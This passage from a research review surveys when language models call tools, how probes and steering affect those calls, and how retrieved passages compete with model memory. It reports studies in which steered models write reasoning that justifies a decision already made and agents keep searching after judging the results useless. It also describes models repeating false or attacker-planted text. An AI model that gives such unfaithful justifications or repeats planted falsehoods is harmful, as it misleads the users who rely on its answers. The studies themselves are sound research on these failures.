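Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced unnecessary calls, but also calls they needed. Qwen3-4B made 77% fewer calls and lost 18.5 points of accuracy. Across the six models, the instruction cut an average of 0.55 calls per easy task and lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. On hard tasks, it cut 0.35 calls and lowered accuracy by 11.1 points.

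Telling the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting removed some unnecessary calls in the Qwen models but made them much worse on hard tasks. It also broke tool use in the Llama models. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The 70B model wrote that it intended to call a tool but produced no valid call in 2,250 tasks, even when the prompt made tool use mandatory. It had expressed the need for a tool but failed to switch from prose to the format that the harness can run.

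For both Llama models, a probe could still predict which tasks needed a tool. The researchers had each model attempt the tasks without tools and labelled the ones it failed as needing a tool. They then trained the probe, a classifier, on the activations at the last token of the prompt, joined across all layers. The probes for the six models had AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

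The remedy, Probe&Prefill, uses this score to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply. While the model processes the prompt, a program reads the activations and compares the probe's output with a cutoff. The program then starts the reply with a short sentence stating either that the model can manage unaided or that it needs a tool. The model continues from there, though it can still act against that sentence. With the cutoff at 0.5, tool calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

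Results varied widely around that average. Qwen3-4B also made 38% fewer calls and lost only 0.7 points, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8. Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points, but it largely ignored the sentence, since its number of calls barely changed as the researchers moved the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9.

The results on chained tasks matter more for underuse. On these tasks, the Llama models called tools too rarely, and the opening sentence made them call tools more often. At the cutoff that worked best, Llama-3.3-70B made 82% more calls and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%. Llama-3.1-8B made 35% more calls and its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2%.

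### Need is harder to read in factual questions

The need for a tool is easier to detect in When2Tool than in most searches. Its hard knowledge tasks ask about things invented for the test, such as the coolant class of "Taskforce Nimbus-73". A classifier can do well on these by detecting an unfamiliar name, and on the hard calculations by detecting a very long number, without any information about the limits of the model's memory.

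The researchers tested this objection by training another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. With nearly the same number of calls, it gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the need probe. At other cutoffs the two were hard to compare, because one made fewer calls and the other was more accurate. The researchers accept that their results don't show that the need probe is independent of surface cues to difficulty.

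They also tested Qwen3-4B on six public sets of factual questions, where AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.84 even when they trained a new probe on each set. The Maryland results on TruthfulQA are consistent with this. A long sum looks hard, but a question about a little-known person can look just like one about a famous person. Prefilling still halved the number of searches on three multi-hop sets without lowering accuracy, although Qwen3-4B answered fewer than 40% of those questions correctly with or without it.

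Neither benchmark targets facts that changed after training. A model trained on 2024 data might name Maduro as president of Venezuela every time it is asked, and these studies don't show that a probe would flag the question.

The best evidence on realistic requests comes from *To Call or Not to Call*, which trained a small neural network to predict when a search was needed from each model's final-layer activations. It then used these predictions to decide when to search on the 500 entity requests. Mistral Small 3.1, which had never searched on these requests by itself, searched on 73% of them, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. GPT-OSS-120B's search rate rose from 30% to 72%, and its score rose from 0.72 to 0.76.

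Searching every time would have scored 0.83 with Mistral and 0.76 with GPT-OSS, so the network's advantage over that fixed rule was that it used fewer searches. On arithmetic problems, the network's decisions lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. A companion network for predicting whether a tool would help was unreliable.

### Whether the model uses the signal

These studies show that a trained classifier can extract information about whether the model needs a tool from its activations, but not that the model itself uses that information. The classifier learned from labels that recorded which questions the model got wrong, and the model had no such labels when it decided whether to call a tool. A high AUROC therefore doesn't support the claim that "models already know when they need a tool."

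The tracing experiment's design also favours its conclusion. The researchers trained the need probe to match measured need, so what they call the model's estimate will tend to be right, and the remaining errors will be attributed to the action. The right angle between the probes is weak evidence too. The TruthfulQA probes had thousands of weights but were trained on fewer than 600 questions, so many different directions would fit the data about equally well. And since the models' calls followed need only loosely, a probe that predicts calls and one that predicts need would have to point in different directions, so the angle may largely reflect the mismatch already shown in the table.

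The Maryland researchers answer part of this with steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. On questions where the model had made the wrong decision, they pushed its activations along the call probe's direction, forwards to induce a call or backwards to suppress one. This corrected between 94.5% and 100% of the wrong decisions in every test but one. In that test, which is the closest to under-search, steering made Qwen3-8B search on 66% of the TruthfulQA questions where it had skipped a needed search. A push of the same size in another direction would have been a useful control, but the call direction clearly has a causal effect.

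They did not steer along the need direction because, they say, no output reveals a model's belief about need, and they say that this half of the account remains correlational. But they could have pushed activations along that direction and counted the search calls. If the model made no more calls, that would support the idea that the signal is disconnected. If it made more, the two stages would be more closely linked than the angle suggests.

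In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes for tool need on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, then deleted the features the probes relied on most. They present this as a test of the probes and leave for future work whether those features control the models' tool calls.

The need label is also strict, because one wrong answer in ten marks a question as needing a search. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the question has a 40% chance of being labeled as needing a search. Yet searching could raise the model's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, which is not worth it if each search is penalized by 0.05 of a correct answer. Some of the skipped searches in the table were therefore sensible.

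The researchers reply that their results are similar overall under other settings. With five runs instead of ten, the share of TruthfulQA questions labeled as needing a search fell from 28.2% to 22.5%, averaged over the four models. These figures cover only how many questions carry the label, but they are enough to set a lower bound on how often the models skipped a needed search. Even if the models had searched on none of the questions that lost the label, they would still have skipped between 43% and 64% of the searches they needed. The strict label therefore inflates the skip rate but can't account for most of it.

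### What the call responds to instead

If need only weakly affects whether a model calls a tool, other factors must matter more. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* identifies two in Qwen3-8B, the prompt's formatting instructions and the wording of the request. With only the part of the prompt that shows how to write a call, the model was almost certain to make one, whatever the request. Adding the list of tools made it sensitive to the request's wording. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutrally worded coding task and 0.004 when the model was asked to discuss or analyse the same task.

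Researchers computed a single vector by averaging the difference in a model's activations between requests to carry out a task and requests to discuss it. Although the vector came only from coding tasks, adding it made the model call a web search tool on all 100 test prompts it would otherwise have answered in text. Subtracting it stopped the calls on all 100 paired prompts that had led to a search. A random vector of the same size changed nothing. The paired prompts differed by one word, so the wording changed the model's decision to search while its knowledge of the subject stayed the same.

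Written reasoning does not reliably correct such a tendency. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small reasoning models. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. The researchers then steered the models, and in one test at the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B switched from answering to calling a tool on 62% of the examples and from calling to answering on 49%.

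When steering changed the model's decision, its reasoning often justified the new one. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't, while the steered model concluded that the user must want the volume set to 100. In many examples steering didn't change the decision, so the reasoning isn't always just a justification. But its tendency to justify a decision already made helps explain why telling a model to think about whether it needs a tool is a weak remedy.

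Asking a model for a plain yes or no on whether it needs a tool is no better. When the Maryland researchers did this, Llama-3.1-8B answered no for all 817 TruthfulQA questions and then made no searches. On 49% of the arithmetic problems, being asked also changed whether Qwen3-8B used the calculator.

Irrelevant details can affect whether a model makes an optional lookup. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door and a register showing which key would open it. The model could inspect a key first, but this would only repeat what the register showed. It inspected a key in 14 of 48 sessions, and in none of 48 when a brief exchange about penguins came before the task. In a separate test, it inspected a key in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first and in 1 of 12 when it was listed second. These results come from one model in a toy task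 where the lookup had no value, so they are weak evidence of how often such details prevent a useful search.

The clearest evidence that a judgment can fail to affect action comes from agents that searched too much, and it doesn't depend on a probe. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents, including Claude models, a search tool that sometimes returned off-topic paragraphs. They asked each agent, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful. Where the researchers recorded these judgments, agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped and answered on no more than 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

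The original prompt didn't include the search limit or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search could have been reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore added both. The smaller models then answered, but mostly at their last permitted step, and when the limit doubled they answered later. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly. Success with the failing tool rose in every model when the harness counted the results the agent judged useless and, after five, allowed it only to answer.

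## How memory and retrieved text compete for the answer

A search can return the right text without changing the model's answer. When the text and the model's memory disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict, the answer may follow either one. Copilot's self-contradictory answer about the pope contained such a conflict. Search agents also often make little use of the evidence they gather over many steps, but single questions allow cleaner tests.

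In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a question closed-book, with no passage in the prompt, and record its answer. They then ask again with a passage that supports a different answer, and check which of the two the model gives. *ReCon* (2026), a recent example, uses three kinds of contradicting passage: those that are false, those that reflect a change over time, and those about another meaning of the same words, as when a search for "Sky Blue" returns a football club.

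Many of these studies report a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

Here $f_m$ is the number of answers that match the model's memory and $f_c$ is the number that match the passage. If 30 answers out of 100 match memory, 60 match the passage and 10 match neither, the ratio is 30/90, or 33%. The ratio doesn't measure which source is right. A model with a ratio of zero would use a reliable news site well, but it would also repeat any falsehood a search returned.

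### Three experiments, 2021 to 2024

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained a version of Google's T5 on a large set of questions, each with one retrieved passage. They tested it on passages in which they had replaced the answer with another name of the same type. For example, they changed a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 to say that it declared war on Taiwan. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

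The memorization ratio covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. It was 29.5% on questions from the model's training set and 1.5% on test questions whose answers had never appeared in training, presumably because the model had little memory of those answers. On familiar questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

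Models also ignored passages more when the passages they saw in training were less relevant. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, with the altered answer marked as correct, the ratio on familiar questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unseen answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model also got better at reading true passages.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that a model can too easily dismiss a passage in which only a name has been swapped. For example, a text that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument still points to Washington. They instead had ChatGPT write a whole new passage supporting the wrong answer, such as one that called Néma the capital of France and cited a government website. They dropped questions on which the model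 changed its answer when shown its own explanation, so the model remembered the remaining answers fairly firmly.

With swapped names, ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly kept their own answers. The new method reversed this result, with memorization ratios of 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when every passage contradicted the model's memory.

When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage supporting the model's memory and one opposing it, the share of answers that followed memory rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. They call this a strong confirmation bias. That fits GPT-4, but ChatGPT's figure is below the 50% expected from a model with no preference. GPT-4 wrote the passage supporting its own memory, while ChatGPT wrote the opposing one, so a preference for familiar phrasing could explain part of GPT-4's result. GPT-4 still kept its remembered answer about half the time when two passages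 opposed it and only one agreed.

Unlike those two experiments, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) separated good decisions from bad ones. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Some passages were accurate, and others contained an answer that the researchers had altered by a set amount.

| Model | Followed a false passage when memory was right | Kept a wrong memory when the passage was right |
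|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |

The second column shows how often a model failed to use a correct passage, an error that makes a successful search useless. This was rare for all of these models, and believing a false passage was at least six times as common. The set contains far more false passages than a real search would return, so the figures don't estimate how often either error happens in practice. They do suggest that, by 2024, a model given one clear and correct passage would usually use it.

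Newer models accept even the crude swaps. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 400 passages with swapped names and 400 fluent ones. The model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than its own for 88% of the swapped-name passages and 98% of the fluent ones. Fluency still helps, but it can't explain most of the difference between the 2021 results and current ones. The T5 model tested in 2021 had trained on many of the test questions and had not been tuned to follow instructions.

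### What shifts the balance

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement in the literature to differences in the situations that studies set up. In one, the model sees only a document and a question. In another, the model's own answer is already part of the conversation when the document arrives. In the third, the instructions name the source that should take precedence.

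The study ran all three on five models with questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions about subjects of varying fame. Each document was a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The table gives the share of questions on which the model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer, obscure subjects | After giving its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
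|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer every time. Instructions changed the results by 29 to 94 percentage points, more than anything else in the study. The instructions worked less well on the two open models, Llama and DeepSeek, which often repeated the false sentence even when told that the document might contain errors.

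The middle columns are harder to interpret because the second prompt in that condition began with a statement that a new source disagreed, which the first condition never included. The models may have resisted because they had already answered, or because the prompt pointed out the conflict. DeepSeek's low figures also don't mean that it kept its answer from memory, since about a quarter of its replies in this condition matched neither answer.

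The gap between obscure and famous subjects is better supported, because several other studies also found it. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, the model kept its answer about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects. Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probabilities of the tokens in the answer it gave without a passage. For every ten percentage points of extra confidence, the model became 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the passage, depending on the type of question.

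Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models relied more on memory. In 17 of the 31 models, reliance on memory was also stronger for countries whose names occur more often in ordinary text. The two largest Qwen3 models did not show this pattern. They trained on so much text that they may have learned even rare facts well.

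Models sometimes appear to defer to the passage only because they don't know the answer. When the prompt contained no conflicting statement, the smaller models in that study couldn't say who wrote any of the test books, so there was no memory for the passage to override.

Fouilhé and colleagues also changed details of the prompt that should not matter. When they kept the same false statement but ended the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of the question, Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory shifted by up to 95 points. A paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised the false answer's share from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, an older open model. In several newer models, the same paragraph lowered that share. A single figure for how much a model relies on its context therefore means little without the prompt used to measure it.

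The models in Wu and colleagues' tests accepted a false value less often the further it was from the truth. From memory, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The reference value was 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted 30 mg from an accurate passage and 45 mg from an altered one, but when the altered value was 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

Adding more text to the prompt weakened the influence of any single passage. With four more retrieved documents, GPT-4o followed the false passage 38% of the time instead of 58%, and Claude Opus followed a correct passage 78% of the time instead of 90% when its memory was wrong.

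### Facts that change

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments with DynamicQA, a set of questions about fixed, changing and disputed facts. The passages given to the models influenced their answers more on facts that never change than on facts that change often, even though models ought to rely least on memory for facts that change.

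Her group had also measured semantic entropy, which captures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers a question repeatedly. Software groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten answers that all name Paris give an entropy of 0. Five that name Scholz and five that name Merz give 0.69. High entropy is a sign that the model's memory contains competing versions of a fact, and one might expect such a model to be easier to persuade.

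Semantic entropy had practically no correlation with whether a passage changed the answer, according to figures from the original study that Jeripity Venkata quotes. Popularity had a weak correlation of 0.10, and how changeable the fact was had the strongest, though still modest, at 0.27. Augenstein calls the result counterintuitive but doesn't offer a tested explanation.

Jeripity Venkata tried to reproduce the pattern on PopQA by counting how often editors had revised each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The count predicted nothing once he controlled for popularity. But PopQA mostly covers facts such as who directed a film, and edits to a database entry seldom mean that such a fact has changed. His result is therefore weak evidence about facts such as who is president or chief executive, where resistance to a retrieved passage does the most damage.

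Models may resist real search results less than they resist the text in these tests. Augenstein's group built another dataset, DRUID, from claims and the web pages retrieved to check them. The pages rarely contradicted the models' memory directly, and models rejected the text less often than synthetic tests imply. The models used a page more when it closely resembled the question, came from a fact-checking site, or was published after the claim. Long pages had less influence.

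### Tool results and code notices

Search is only one source of outside text. A calculator, a database or a code interpreter returns results that may also contradict the model's memory, and Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, call this a tool-memory conflict. They define it as any question $q$ for which the model's answer alone differs from its answer with a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$:

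$$f(q) \neq f(q;\mathcal{T})$$

In an ordinary agent, the model reads tool results the same way it reads retrieved passages, because the harness always puts them in the prompt. Some researchers treat the two as different in kind, partly because the model can't attend to tool output unless something adds it to the prompt.

Researchers looked for conflicts by asking each model to answer questions from standard tests of maths, science and general knowledge, first using only its memory and then using only tools. The two answers differed on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Groq.

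Which answer was right also depended on the model:

| Model | Tool answer right, memory wrong | Memory right, tool answer wrong | Different answers, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (Groq) | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

Always trusting the tool would help GPT-4o but badly hurt the Groq model. The calculator presumably works no worse for the smaller model, so that model probably sends it the wrong sums or misreads the result, an error Cheng and colleagues list among the sources of conflict. They also tried prompts that warned of misinformation, prompts that recast the question as one about someone's opinion, and extra retrieved text, but none resolved the conflicts well.

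This conflict comes up constantly in programming, because libraries change after a model's cutoff and the current documentation contradicts what the model learned. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *That's Deprecated!* with three small Llama 3 models. They had each model solve a Python exercise, identified the functions it used, and then gave it the exercise again with a notice that one of these functions was deprecated or that another had replaced it.

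All three models kept using the old function most of the time. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter models followed the notice more often than the 1-billion one. On questions about capitals and Olympic winners, by contrast, the larger models had relied more on memory. Naming a replacement did not help. The 8-billion-parameter model often wrote code with both functions, and code that followed a replacement notice was less often correct than code that followed a plain deprecation notice.

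These notices were invented, and some were implausible. The models most often ignored those that declared a basic Python operator obsolete, which a sensible programmer would also doubt. The result is a reason for caution about small models, but it does not measure how today's coding agents treat real documentation. It suggests that a coding task is harder than a factual question, because using the new information means changing a whole solution instead of copying one name.

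### Inside the model

Several groups have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from memory or from retrieved text when the two conflict. A language model is a stack of layers, each with multiple attention heads. At every position in the text, a head selects some earlier tokens and copies information from them into the activations used to predict the next token.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scored each attention head by how strongly it affected the probability of the remembered answer and of the passage's answer. It called the top 5% on the first score "memory heads" and the top 5% on the second "context heads". When a passage gives Lyon as the capital of France, the context heads carry "Lyon" to the last position while the memory heads carry "Paris". Both kinds are in the middle and late layers, and the conflict arises where their contributions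 combine. If the labels were stable, an engineer could switch off the memory heads whenever a trustworthy passage was present.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that an attention head that promotes the passage's answer in one prompt may promote the remembered answer in another, even when the conflict changes only slightly. Fouilhé and colleagues, who summarise this finding, add that switching off several heads together does not produce the sum of their separate effects. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* also gives a theoretical reason why one head can play both roles. In a simplified model with one attention layer, ordinary training to predict the next token puts copying from the context and recalling facts into the same head.

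Other work finds more regularity in the activations as a whole. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identified a single direction in the activations that pass from layer to layer. Pushing the activations one way along this direction makes the model favour the passage, and pushing them the other way makes it favour memory. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts also worked when the model had to answer from retrieved documents or follow written rules. This is compatible with unstable heads, since different heads could push along the same direction in different prompts.

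Models choose between the remembered answer and the retrieved one late in the network. Fouilhé and colleagues used each layer's activations to calculate the probabilities of the two answers, and in every model family these separated clearly only in the second half of the network. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* located part of the mechanism in Qwen3-8B by scrambling one component of the activations in layers 20 to 23. This reduced the share of swapped passages that the model followed from 88% to 37%, but hardly changed its accuracy on yes-or-no questions from memory. With fluent passages the share fell only from 98% to 85%, so the model must have other ways of using a text that argues its point well.

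### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding pushes a model toward the passage without retraining it. At each token, the software runs the model twice, once with the passage and once without, and compares the probabilities. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, give the rule as

$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{ctx}}(y)\left[\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

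Here $p_{\text{ctx}}(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ with the passage, $p_{\text{mem}}(y)$ is its probability without it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The symbol $\propto$ means the software rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0$, the rule is ordinary decoding.

Take a model that remembers Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and has just retrieved an article naming Friedrich Merz. With invented probabilities, only two possible answers and $\alpha = 1$, the rule works like this:

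| | Scholz | Merz |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| With the article | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| $p_{\text{ctx}}^2 / p_{\text{mem}}$ | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| After rescaling | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The article made Merz four times as probable, but Scholz was still more probable, so ordinary decoding would have given the outdated answer. Context-aware decoding amplifies the change the article caused, which makes Merz the more probable answer.

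The arithmetic is the same as in the Scholz and Merz example if an article wrongly says that the capital of France is Lyon. The model would have answered Paris without the article, but it now answers Lyon with a probability of 80%, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the article is true.

To test how often this matters, Jiang and colleagues sorted questions separately for each model. A model's memory counted as right only if it answered three versions of a question correctly, and as wrong only if it missed all three. The researchers then supplied correct or altered passages. These are the shares of exactly correct answers for two of the four models, with $\alpha = 1$:

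| Model and method | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, context-aware | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, ordinary | 86.5% | 1.8% | 93.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, context-aware | 66.0% | 0.5% | 72.5% |

The models already followed almost every false passage under ordinary decoding, so the method could not make the results in the middle column much worse. For example, when asked for the capital of France with a passage that said Lyon, all four models answered Lyon with or without the method.

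The larger loss came where the passage was right. The models had mostly been following the passage there too, and the extra push distorted the rest of the reply. Suppose a model has written the correct answer, "Sudan", and can now stop or continue. If stopping has a probability of 0.9 from memory and 0.7 with the passage, context-aware decoding gives stopping a score of $0.7^2/0.9 = 0.54$ and continuing a score of $0.3^2/0.1 = 0.90$, so the model continues 62% of the time. In the actual tests, Llama 3 8B, asked which country has the most pyramids, copied a sentence from the passage. Qwen instead stopped too early, cutting "Alexander Fleming" down to "Alexander".

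Exact matching exaggerates some of this harm because it rejects answers with extra words, which most users would accept. But even on a more lenient score based on shared words, Qwen fell from 93 to 50 out of 100 when the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong.

*CoCoA* (2025) had already argued that a fixed $\alpha$ adjusts the output too much when memory and passage agree and too little when they conflict subtly. Its own method varies the strength of the adjustment at each token. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, however, it lowered Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, from 29.0% with ordinary decoding to 6.8%.

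Their alternative compares the model's highest token probability with the passage to its highest without it, then shifts the output toward the passage or the model's memory, whichever makes the model more confident. The size of the shift depends on how much the two distributions differ. With false passages, accuracy rose to between 16% and 33% across the four models. In the other two conditions, it stayed close to that of ordinary decoding or improved.

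That is progress, but most false passages still won, and the rule can also favour outdated memory over retrieved text. In the example above, the top answer has a probability of 0.90 from memory and 0.60 from the article, so the method would move toward memory. It would correctly keep Paris, but it would also keep Scholz, which is out of date. As with Maduro's capture, confidence is a poor guide to facts that changed after the cutoff.

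### When memory should win

Retrieved text is sometimes worse than what the model already knows. It may be false, outdated, satirical or irrelevant, or an attacker may have planted it. Wu and colleagues note that Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found jokes.

Even an irrelevant passage can stop a model from giving a correct answer from memory. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions it had answered firmly without a passage, this time adding one that was off-topic. It repeated its earlier answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" on 72% of the questions. Llama 2 7B took its answer from the irrelevant text 92% of the time.

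A simple calculation shows what a good policy would weigh. Suppose memory gives one answer and the passage another, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent. If memory is right with probability $m$ and the passage with probability $r$, the probability that the passage is right, given that they disagree, is

$$\frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m)+m(1-r)}$$

The retrieved text's chance of being right exceeds one half exactly when $r$ is greater than $m$. Suppose a news site that is right 95% of the time names the current holder of an office, and the model's information is old enough that $m$ is 0.7. The formula gives the site an 89% chance of being right. If the same site named Lyon as the capital of France, where $m$ is perhaps 0.999, its chance would be 2%. The policy would follow the site on the office holder but not on the capital.

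Models do not track either quantity well. The value of $r$ should depend on who published the passage and when, but models respond to where it appears in the prompt. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on contradictory passages and found a consistent bias toward the earlier one. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the older models PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B strongly favored the later passage. Models also tend to favor the answer that most passages give, which is reasonable only if the passages are independent, since five sites that copied one press release provide about as much evidence as one.

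The value of $m$ should fall with time for facts that can change. Models resist retrieved text more when a fact is popular, whether or not that fact can change. This works for capitals but fails for heads of government, who are well known but get replaced. Estimating $m$ requires the model's cutoff, the current date and a rough idea of how long such facts usually stay true. The model's confidence in a closed-book answer doesn't account for any of these. Language models used as graders have the same problem and sometimes override the reference answer they are given because it contradicts their memory.

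Confidence is still useful for facts that have not changed. Wu and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with and without the passage, each relative to its usual level, and kept the more confident answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. By the study's overall measures, errors from believing false passages fell by about two thirds, but errors from keeping a wrong memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The method could therefore do more harm than good with a reliable search engine, which returns few false passages.

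In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the model three scores: how relevant the passage is to the question, how factually consistent the passage and question are, and how likely the model is to answer correctly unaided. They report that the model found more answers it didn't already know and followed fewer misleading passages than with plain prompting. The results need independent confirmation, since one of the models listed in the paper, "Llama-3-13B", doesn't match any size that Meta released. None of the three scores measures the reliability of the source, and Jiang and colleagues report the same gap in their own method.

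A designer who knows which source to trust can tell the model, and Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that the leading commercial models will mostly comply. This is largely enough for a company assistant that answers from the company's own policy documents, but not for an assistant that searches the open web, because the same blanket instruction to follow the documents made all five models repeat every false sentence they read.

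## How search agents use the web to check their own guesses

In most conflict experiments, a model gets one passage and one question. A search agent may run dozens of searches on a single question, and its memory can influence which names it searches for, which pages it opens and when it stops. An agent can therefore search many times and still depend on what it already knew.

*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) concludes from three tests that search agents often form a hypothesis from parametric knowledge and use the web mainly to confirm it, which the paper calls intrinsic knowledge dependence. It looked for this dependence on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One question, for example, asks for the name of a learning institution and gives clues such as a three-day event it held in 2002.

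### Removing the tools

Six models first answered the BrowseComp questions without search, with four attempts per question. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. With search, these two models scored 69.8% and 73.0% by the same measure, so MiniMax reached about three fifths of its score with search before looking anything up.

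Counting the best of four attempts inflates the score of a model that guesses. If MiniMax were equally likely to get each question right, a 14% chance per attempt would be enough to score 44.5%. Its actual average accuracy per attempt must be at least that high, because its chance of success varies between questions. The prompt also included an instruction to make a best educated guess when unsure.

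Still, other tests confirm that large models know many of the answers without searching. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got 24.0% with no tools and no written reasoning, according to *Section 6*, a third party's summary of the model's system card. Small models know far fewer. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and several open agents of 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions from the same set, and nearly all scored close to zero without search.

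A closed-book score can't show how a model came to know an answer. The test's questions and answers may have leaked into its training data, or it may have learned enough about the world to work the answer out. Fan and colleagues argue that broad knowledge is enough to answer the questions even without a leak. Either way, part of a BrowseComp score doesn't measure search.

### Removing the evidence

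In the next test, Fan and colleagues kept the search tool but deleted the documents that support each answer, leaving irrelevant pages and pages that only looked relevant. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with 830 of its questions and a fixed library of about 100,000 documents, in which the benchmark's makers had labelled the supporting documents.

| Model | Closed-book | Search with evidence removed |
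|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than without search. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents use search to confirm their own hypotheses and go wrong when they can't find confirmation.

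The result only partly fits that account. An agent that relied on its memory would have given the remembered answer even after its search found nothing, and would have scored about 26%. Agents that can answer from memory but don't after a failed search are giving the search too much weight, which is nearly the opposite of relying too much on memory.

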